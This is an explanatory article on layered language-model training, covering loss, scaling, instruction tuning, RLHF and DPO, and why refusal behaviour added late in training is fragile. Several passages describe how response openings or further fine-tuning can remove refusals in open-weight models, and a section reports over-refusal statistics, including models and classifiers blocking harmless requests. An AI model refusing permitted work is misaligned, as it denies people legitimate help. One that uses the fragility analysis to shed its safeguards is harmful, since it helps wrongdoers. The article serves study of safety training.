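# Layered training of language models and the fragility of added safety behaviour

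## What does a language model learn from predicting text?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Choosing a piece, adding it to the end and running the program again produces writing, one piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, which their developers train in layers. In the first and by far the largest layer, *pretraining*, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. This produces a *base model*, which holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Later, much smaller layers turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests.

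Those refusals have proved much easier to weaken or remove than the underlying knowledge. Most explanations of this fragility are based on how little of a model's training teaches it to refuse, and how much it has already learned by then.

### Tokens, weights and the loss

The pieces of text, called *tokens*, can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or line breaks. A typical vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens. The model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that determine which probabilities it outputs for a given text, and training consists of changing them. Few developers publish how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of its family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

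Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts. That measure is the *loss*:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on the earlier tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, that token adds −log 0.25 = 1.39 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand adds 6.91. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the earlier ones.

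Developers usually quote the average loss per token, or its exponential, the *perplexity*. An average loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the same measure as the ability of a raw pretrained model to compress the information in text.

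In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and produces, at every position, probabilities for the next token. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The training program computes the loss, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower it, and moves every weight a tiny distance that way. The smaller Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, which comes to roughly 1.4 million steps.

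### The stages in order

Olmo 3 comes in several variants. The one that Ettinger and colleagues call Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, went through these stages:

| Stage | Material | 7-billion model | 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code, maths pages | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | High-quality web text, synthetic maths, code and question-answer data | 100 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens, in each of two parallel runs |
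| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining text | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Instruction tuning | Requests with good answers | 45.4 billion tokens | 45.2 billion tokens |
| Preference training | Pairs of a better and a worse answer | 150,000 pairs | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with an automatic score for each answer | 1,400 steps | 750 steps |

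The stages in the first three rows all use next-token prediction and together produce the base model. The last three make up *post-training*. For the smaller model, pretraining accounts for about 97% of the tokens used through the end of instruction tuning. The middle stages made up a far larger share of training for SmolLM3, another openly documented model, than for Olmo. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and then 3.2 trillion in the middle stages. Its post-training data was still about a third of one per cent of the total, at 37.5 billion tokens.

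The imbalance in compute is similar. Ettinger and colleagues put the base model at over 90% of the total. The larger model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training. Much of the post-training time went on trying out settings and evaluating the results. Post-training's share can grow, though. After the first release, the team ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, using about 12% as much processor time as pretraining had.

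About 90,000 of the 2.27 million instruction-tuning prompts, or 4%, came from safety datasets. If those examples were of average length, they would make up roughly 0.03% of all the tokens the smaller model trained on. They were probably shorter, since worked maths solutions are long. Preference training added about 12,000 more safety prompts. These are rough figures for one model family from a non-profit laboratory, and a company concerned about legal liability may well use more safety data. But the order of magnitude is what matters for the argument about fragility, and the share seems unlikely to be a hundred times larger elsewhere.

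The base model and the assistant are also less clearly separated than the table suggests. About 6% of Olmo's midtraining text was instruction data, and another 8% was written-out reasoning. The team included both to prepare the model for post-training. Midtraining used under 2% of the tokens, but it raised the smaller model's score on the team's maths tests from 23.5 to 59.8. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, rose only from 62.3 to 66.9. Some of the maths gain came from practice, because part of the midtraining mix consisted of new problems modelled on one benchmark's training questions. Still, midtraining greatly improved what the model could do with its existing knowledge but added rather little to that knowledge.

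Who can train a model further, and possibly remove its safeguards, depends on how it was released. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, so anyone can continue the training step described above on any text they like. Ettinger and colleagues reserve *fully open* for a release that also includes the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. Olmo 3 is fully open, while Alibaba's Qwen models are only open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and outsiders can train the model further only if the developer sells that as a service.

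### Why a low loss takes knowledge

Nothing in the loss formula mentions grammar or facts. They come in because text is easier to predict with them than without.

In a sentence that begins "The keys to the old cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet", so a model that has learned agreement will put more probability on "are" than on "is". After "The capital of Australia is", thousands of words would be grammatical, and only the fact that the capital is Canberra narrows them to one. A model could in principle memorise the answer to "17 × 6 =", but there are far too many multiplication problems to memorise them all, and a procedure for multiplying will lower the loss on all of them at once. Training likewise favours whatever helps the model predict the last line of a proof, or a line of a program that uses a variable defined forty lines earlier.

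A language model also has to learn how different people write, because the same opening words continue one way in a court judgment and another way in a teenager's forum post. It has to infer the kind of text from vocabulary, spelling and layout, and then continue in the same style. Olmo's pretraining text was 76% web pages, 14% academic documents and 7% code, and the rest was maths pages, research papers and a small amount of Wikipedia. A model that predicts all of it well must be able to imitate a very wide range of authors, including rude, mistaken and dishonest ones. Training on prediction favours some of these authors over others only because they are more common in the text.

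This argument shows what the loss rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that a given model has learned the real regularity rather than a superficial correlate. Where the two predict equally well, the loss is the same. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this. In Olmo's midtraining text, 83% of the synthetic reasoning passages open with the word "Okay". The researchers took the smaller Olmo model from before midtraining and trained it on a 10-billion-token sample of the midtraining text, with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. They then started the model's answers to maths problems with the word "Chicken". It got 37.2% right, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text and tested the same way. The model trained on the edited text had learned that "chicken" comes before careful working, though it still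 used the word for the bird in other contexts.

### Scale

By 2020 researchers had noticed that the loss falls in a remarkably regular way as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted power laws such as $L(N) = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$, where $N$ is the number of weights and the other two letters are constants fitted to the data, and found similar laws for the amount of data and of compute. Later work added a floor. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives,

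$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

with $C$ standing for model size, data or compute. The floor $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. A common interpretation, which *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) traces to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is that it represents the entropy of natural text, the part of writing that really is unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ tends to be small. With a value of 0.05, picked here only for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and a hundred times removes about 21%. So progress by scale alone was predictable and very expensive.

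Why the curves have this shape is still unsettled. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives evidence that the shape does not come only from power laws in language itself, where a few words are very common and most are rare. In its experiments, small transformers, the network design behind nearly all language models, learned to predict random walks on a random graph that contained no power laws, and the loss still followed a power law.

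OpenAI's GPT-3, the other landmark of 2020, had 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that the model could perform a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, and that on some tasks it came close to models trained specifically for them. This ability follows fairly directly from the objective of predicting text. If a page contains three English sentences, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the next text is very likely to be the French translation of the fourth. GPT-3 was a base model, and for a while people mainly used base models by writing such pages.

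Training a language model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, an approximation that *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) restates from earlier literature. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that gives about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly five hundred times as many as the Olmo 3 run.

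However, developers no longer make every new flagship model much larger than the last. Each GPT release used to be around a hundred times larger than the one before, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, but GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, backslashN (2026) cited Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including post-training. A reply pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

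Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so it cannot be used to predict whether the eventual assistant will refuse any requests.

### A base model and a plain question

A base model given the line "What is the capital of Australia?" will continue the document. "Canberra" is one plausible continuation. Another is "What is the capital of New Zealand?", because lists of quiz questions are common on the web. The model could also continue with a row of multiple-choice options or a remark about how many people get this wrong. It may well have learned the answer, but the line could come from several kinds of page, and only some of them would give the answer next.

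Wang and colleagues showed that the first words of a response can change how a model writes the rest, even when its weights stay the same. When they began the Olmo base model's response to a maths problem with "Answer", it tended to write a short answer line, and its internal states became more similar to those produced by short question-and-answer documents. Other openings led to textbook-style exposition or to long deliberation in which the model kept checking its work. Self-checking phrases appeared in 97% of responses after the deliberation opening and 5% after the exposition opening. In another version of the data edit, the researchers replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay" in short question-and-answer documents. After training on the edited data, the model continued responses that began with "Okay" by posing a new question instead of solving the one given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

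Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team saw the same tendency when they tested how to format their instruction data. Chat software wraps each turn of a conversation in special marker tokens, and the team compared small midtraining runs with and without these markers. The model trained on text with the markers inserted them throughout its own output. Its score on a set of school maths problems dropped from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The team removed the markers from the midtraining data and saved them for instruction tuning.

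So a base model has abilities but no fixed role in which to use them. Instruction tuning and later training stages give it one.

### Harmful knowledge and the wording of refusals

The loss is computed the same way for a paragraph about making a poison as for one about making bread. If predicting the next token requires knowing the right temperature or reagent, a model that has learned it gets a lower loss. Large web collections do contain such material. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a project to build safer training text. The project took passages that a classifier had rated significantly harmful from FineWeb, a standard web corpus, and turned each one into a dialogue that ends in a refusal. Developers also filter their data. Olmo's team, for instance, blocked spam and adult sites by web address. But a good deal of dangerous knowledge appears in ordinary chemistry papers, security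 manuals and news reports, and much of it also has harmless uses.

A model also learns from this text what a refusal looks like. Help desks, librarians, doctors answering letters and moderators closing threads all decline requests in writing, and more recently so do chatbots. Olmo's web pages run up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so they presumably contain a fair number of copied chatbot answers, including apologetic refusals. Its midtraining also drew on Tülu 3, an earlier instruction-tuning collection with a safety portion. A base model can therefore write an idiomatic refusal, but it lacks a strong tendency to do so when somebody asks for something harmful.

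Papers disagree about whether base models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that they do not. But in the four models it measured, harmful and harmless requests already produce different internal activity in the base model, along the same dimension that governs refusal in the finished assistant. The paper interprets this to mean that safety training repurposes a distinction the base model already draws. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that base models do refuse some harmful instructions. Both are probably right about the models they looked at, because a base model's refusals depend on the kind of document it seems to be continuing, and newer training text contains more refusals.

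### Measuring refusal

Researchers compare models on this point with a fairly standard procedure. They give the model a set of harmful requests, and a second model, the judge, decides whether each answer actually provides the harmful content. The share of answers that do is the *harmful-response rate*, which papers also call the harmfulness rate or the attack success rate.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the Olmo base model, using 200 unsafe prompts and a classifier to judge the responses. They added 250 safe prompts in similar language, such as a request about stopping a Python process, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look ideal. They again varied only how the response began. The base model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the unsafe prompts after one opening and 42.4% after another. A third opening made it refuse both safe and unsafe requests.

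That spread is a reason to read harmful-response rates with caution. Each rate describes a model under particular conditions, with a particular set of requests and a particular judge, so rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable. The harmful-response rate and the refusal rate also need not add up to 100%, because a base model can produce text that neither refuses the request nor helps a wrongdoer. Test sets are often small as well, which makes the measured rates less precise. With 200 requests and one answer to each, chance alone will typically move the measured rate about two percentage points above or below a true rate of 10%.

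The harmful-response rate compares outcomes. To compare the probabilities behind them, researchers use the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and an assistant refuses a request 90% of the time while its base model refuses it 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) = 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The order of the two distributions usually matters. Between a model that refuses half the time and one that refuses 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51 nats in one direction and 0.37 in the other.

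The average next-token loss equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the text's true distribution to the model's. Training cannot change the entropy, so pretraining lowers the loss only by shrinking the divergence, which pulls the model's probabilities towards those of its training text. Post-training then shifts them again, and developers often limit how far. The objective in Olmo 3's preference training, for example, contains an implicit KL penalty for moving away from the model at the start of that stage. Researchers can also use KL divergence to find where in an answer two models differ. Wang and colleagues gave a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths the same preceding text, and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The divergence peaked at the first two tokens of the response and stayed small after that.

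## How does instruction tuning turn a text predictor into an assistant that refuses?

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on text in which an assistant replies. The simplest version is *instruction tuning*, also called supervised fine-tuning, which uses instructions paired with good answers.

The training step is the same as in pretraining, except that the loss covers only part of the text. If $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer and $h_t$ is the part of the answer before it, the usual loss is

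$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, h_t)$$

The model still reads the instruction, but the loss excludes the instruction's tokens, so this training doesn't push the model to predict what a user will ask. After training on enough of these pairs, the model is much more likely to follow a question about the capital of Australia with "Canberra" than with another quiz question.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested how far instruction tuning would carry over to kinds of instruction that a model had never practised. They used a Google model with 137 billion weights. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings for each, and grouped them into twelve clusters by type of task. To test translation, for example, they tuned a version of the model on every cluster except translation. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20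 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. The tuning used at most 246 million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

This gain depended on the instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained on the same inputs and outputs without them, the model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Tuning helped little on tasks that already looked like text to continue, such as choosing the end of a sentence, and FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven such datasets. Both results fit the idea that FLAN had mainly learned to treat an instruction as something to carry out. Models with 8 billion weights or fewer got worse at unfamiliar tasks after tuning, perhaps because the practice tasks used up their capacity. That was probably a limit of the models and data of the time, since the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models follow instructions well.

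### InstructGPT and learning from comparisons

FLAN's training data came from academic exercises, most of which had short answers that a program could mark. But open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests from OpenAI's customers, and classification and question answering only about 18%. A request for a short story has no single right answer, and people find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to write a good one.

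In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) based a training method on such comparisons. They hired about 40 contractors and turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

The first was ordinary instruction tuning on about 13,000 prompts, with answers that the contractors had written. For the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these to train a *reward model*, a language model of 6 billion weights that outputs a single number for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Training fits those numbers to the contractors' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

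$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split, and if A's reward is higher by 2, it predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had trained on, so they predicted a contractor's choices roughly as well as another contractor would have.

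The third step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changed the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and a language model that optimises the score hard enough will learn to produce odd text that scores well. The team therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the score when the model moved away from the one produced by the first step. The whole procedure became known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) classes RLHF as one of several kinds of preference training, though people often use the name for all of them.

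Contractors who compared answers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions. Customers had written most of the test prompts for earlier instruction-tuned models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3 itself. The small model was much better at giving people what they had asked for, and this mattered more to them than any advantage GPT-3 had in knowledge. Training the largest InstructGPT took about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3.

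InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, however, because its training data put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. When asked for toxic text, the models wrote more of it than GPT-3 did. The team left refusals to later work. Training a model to follow instructions does not teach it to decline harmful ones, and a model with only the first kind of training is more useful to a wrongdoer than the base model was.

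### Reweighting what the model already does

The third step of InstructGPT's training has a simple mathematical core, which also shows what this kind of training can do to refusals. Leaving aside some details, the algorithm looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The second is the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that sets the price of moving away from it. The best possible $\pi$ has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate from earlier work:

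$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a base model refuses a certain harmful request 10% of the time and otherwise complies, that refusing earns 2 more units of reward than complying, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds of a refusal then rise by a factor of $e^{2/0.5} = e^4$, or about 55, from 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 to 6.07, which is a probability of 86%.

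The best model still complies 14% of the time, even though refusing always gets a higher reward, because the KL penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point. If compliance gets a reward of zero, the untrained model scores 0.20 on the objective. A model that always refuses scores 0.85 because it has moved so far, while the model that refuses 86% of the time scores 0.92. A smaller $\beta$ would push the refusal rate closer to 100%, and with $\beta$ at 1 it would reach only 45%.

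The formula multiplies the starting probability, so the result depends heavily on how often the base model already refuses. If it had refused once in a million attempts, the same reward would raise that to about once in 18,000, which is still too rare to be useful. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. This is one reason to do instruction tuning first, since demonstrations make refusals common enough for the reward to reinforce.

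The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of harmful answers that earn the same reward. If one was three times as likely as another before training, it is still three times as likely afterwards. The total probability of harmful answers has dropped from 90% to 14%, but the model can still produce them. Training this model again with the same reward of 2, but for compliance instead of refusal, returns the refusal rate to 10%.

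That argument applies to the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. A training run takes a limited number of steps and changes weights that all of the model's behaviour shares, and it can have side effects that the formula leaves out. Researchers also dispute whether post-training sometimes adds abilities as well as bringing out existing ones. But the example shows that how often a model refuses can change greatly without any change in what it could say if it complied.

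### Preference training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to simplify the procedure. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward is therefore a measure of how much more probable training has made it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, that second term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry formula then needs only the language model's own probabilities. The loss for a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ becomes

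$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\rho(y)$ is an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. This is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. Before the first step, the model is identical to its reference, both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Training reduces it by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the preferred answer is a refusal, reaching a predicted preference of 88% means raising the odds of that refusal against the other answer 55-fold, exactly as in the earlier example.

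DPO needs no separate reward model, and the model being trained doesn't have to write any answers during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as PPO. However, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, which may not include the mistakes it makes later in training.

### A pipeline from 2025

By the time of Olmo 3, other models did most of the work that contractors had done before. About 42% of the instruction-tuning prompts for the smaller Think model were maths and science problems, 30% were programming tasks, and 20% were chat or requests with precise constraints. Ettinger and colleagues used an open-weight model, QwQ-32B, to write many of the maths and programming answers. They used another, DeepSeek R1, to write the answers to the chat and safety prompts, including its reasoning.

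Think's preference training also used pairs of answers that nobody had ranked. For each prompt, the team treated an answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights as the better one and an answer from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion as the worse one. A development version of Olmo averaged 70.3 on a set of tests. Training it further on the better answers alone lowered its score to 64.5, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. Olmo had apparently learned all it could from imitating answers of that quality, but it could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

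The last stage was reinforcement learning. On *checkable tasks*, a program supplied the reward by comparing a maths result with the known solution, running tests on code, or checking whether a reply obeyed constraints such as a word limit. For general chat, which no program can mark, a judge model gave a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's average. If three of eight attempts at a problem are right, the average is 0.375. Training then makes the right attempts, with an advantage of 0.625, more probable and the wrong ones, with −0.375, less probable.

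When all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. A behaviour therefore has to turn up by chance before this method can strengthen it. If a model does something in 10% of its attempts, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one example. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty at this stage, as many developers now do, because it restricts how far the model can change and they found training stable without it. Without the penalty, the reweighting formula doesn't strictly apply, but the method still depends on what the model already does.

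The team also made an Instruct variant, which answers without writing out its reasoning first. The table shows the share of safety prompts at each stage and the 7-billion-parameter models' scores on the team's combined safety tests, where higher is better.

| Stage | Think: safety prompts | Think: safety score | Instruct: safety prompts | Instruct: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 4.0% | 65.8 | 5.1% | 89.5 |
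| Preference training | 5.9% | 67.7 | 10.3% | 89.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | No safety category | 70.7 | No safety category | 87.6 |

Both variants had most of their final score by the end of instruction tuning. Doubling the share of safety prompts in Instruct's preference training made almost no difference, and the larger Instruct model's score fell during that training, from 92.1 to 88.9.

The 24-point gap between the two variants after instruction tuning might come from the source of the answers they were trained on, since the amount of safety data does not explain it. Think learned its refusals from DeepSeek R1, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output scored only 63.6 on the same tests. If the source is the cause, a model that learns safety from another model's answers also picks up that model's lapses.

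The larger Think model's safety score is harder to explain. It rose from 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning to 83.6 after 2,300, although the training data had no safety category. Some of the chat prompts came from Tülu 3, the older collection with a safety portion, so they may have included a few harmful requests. The judge model may also have given higher scores to more careful answers. Both explanations are guesses, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's safety from the share of its training data labelled as safety.

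### Ways of teaching refusals

The most direct way to teach a model to refuse is to train it on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. It can also learn from preference data that ranks a refusal above a compliant reply. Early refusals were formulaic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Meta's Llama 3.1 models also had a stock sentence each. A model can easily learn a fixed sentence from a few thousand examples, but this puts the whole decision into the opening words of the answer, which affects how people get round the refusal. Newer models vary their wording and usually give a reason.

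Both methods need people to decide what the model should have done for each request. In 2022 Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, which hands much of that work to a model with a written list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train on the rewritten version. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace the human comparisons about harm. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human contribution to this line of work as a text rubric. Developers can easily change the rules and generate new data, but the judging model's misreadings of a principle also become training data.

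OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, used for its o1 and o3 models, also trains the model to reason about the rules. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record both the reasoning and the answer. A second model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train a new model on the remaining request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules when it sees only the request. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing when the policy requires it.

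Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI found that this still left too much depending on how a request sounded. They asked o3 for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge in two ways. It answered in full when the wording was neutral and refused outright when the wording suggested bad intent. Their alternative, *safe-completion* training, scores the answer instead of the request. One model rates how well the answer keeps to the policy, $s$, and how helpful it is, $h$, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

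$$r = h \cdot s$$

With made-up numbers, a complete set of dangerous instructions might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a score of 0. A bare refusal is completely safe but not very helpful, so it might score 0.2. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a legitimate source could score 0.6. A well-explained refusal also counts as helpful, so the model still has a good option when it can't safely fulfill any part of the request.

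OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. To isolate its effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with each kind of safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. The team also reports that it was more helpful, but they averaged each model's helpfulness only over its safe answers, so the two averages cover somewhat different sets of answers and are slightly harder to compare.

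The training method affects how a model computes a refusal as well as how it words one. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught refusals to three open-weight models using plain demonstrations, demonstrations with reasoning, and preference pairs. In all three models, training on reasoning produced a distinct internal way of computing refusals. But no method produced refusals that were at once spread across many components, harmless to general ability and easy to correct with small edits.

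### Refusing harmless requests

Anything that makes refusals more likely can also make a model refuse harmless requests, a problem researchers call *over-refusal*. If the reward model has learned to favour refusals whenever certain words appear, it will also favour them somewhat when a harmless request contains those words. Suppose a model refuses such a request 2% of the time and the reward model wrongly gives refusals 1 extra point. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds of refusal rise about sevenfold, and the model now refuses 13% of the time. The classic tests for over-refusal use homonyms and figures of speech, such as questions about "killing" a computer process.

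Models that score higher on safety also tend to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a study of 32 leading models from 2025 that found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal rate, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because developers who worry more about harm may simply accept more false alarms, which alone would produce a strong correlation. The safe-completion results suggest that a better training signal can improve safety and reduce over-refusal at once. Still, Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones.

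Researchers also disagree about which refusals count as mistakes. The usual tests count a refusal as a mistake only if the request is harmless. *Blind Refusal* examines requests for help getting round rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The usual tests would not count refusing these requests as a mistake, because they involve breaking a rule, but the paper argues that a model fails if it refuses without considering whether the rule deserves to be followed.

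Over-refusal has become harder to measure as refusals have become less uniform. Older studies often detected refusals by searching answers for stock phrases. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared that method with a judge's verdicts on the same answers. For GPT-5 mini, the phrase search found refusals in 32.8% of cases and the judge in 20.9%, because the model often opened with an apology and then answered anyway. For Claude Opus 5, the phrase search found fewer refusals than the judge, 7.0% against 11.5%, because the model tended to decline in a conversational tone.

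Some refusals come from separate classifiers that companies run alongside the model, which can stop a request before the model has finished answering. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult but harmless prompts, such a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of what looked like the model's over-refusal, and further training of the model would not change those refusals.

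## Does later training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Post-training uses a small part of a model's data and compute, yet it turns a text predictor into something people can use. A popular explanation is that the model already has the abilities and post-training only brings them out. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while post-training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. "Alignment" here means making a model act as an assistant, whether or not the assistant is safe.

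If the hypothesis is right, a few good examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues trained a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, totalling about 750,000 tokens. They chose 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an older instruction dataset. The questions varied widely, but the answers shared one style. They used no preference training.

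Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers helped, but adding more examples of the same kind made little difference.

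Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used no later training in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They put the same general instruction and three example exchanges before each request and let a base model continue the text. On 1,000 instructions, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

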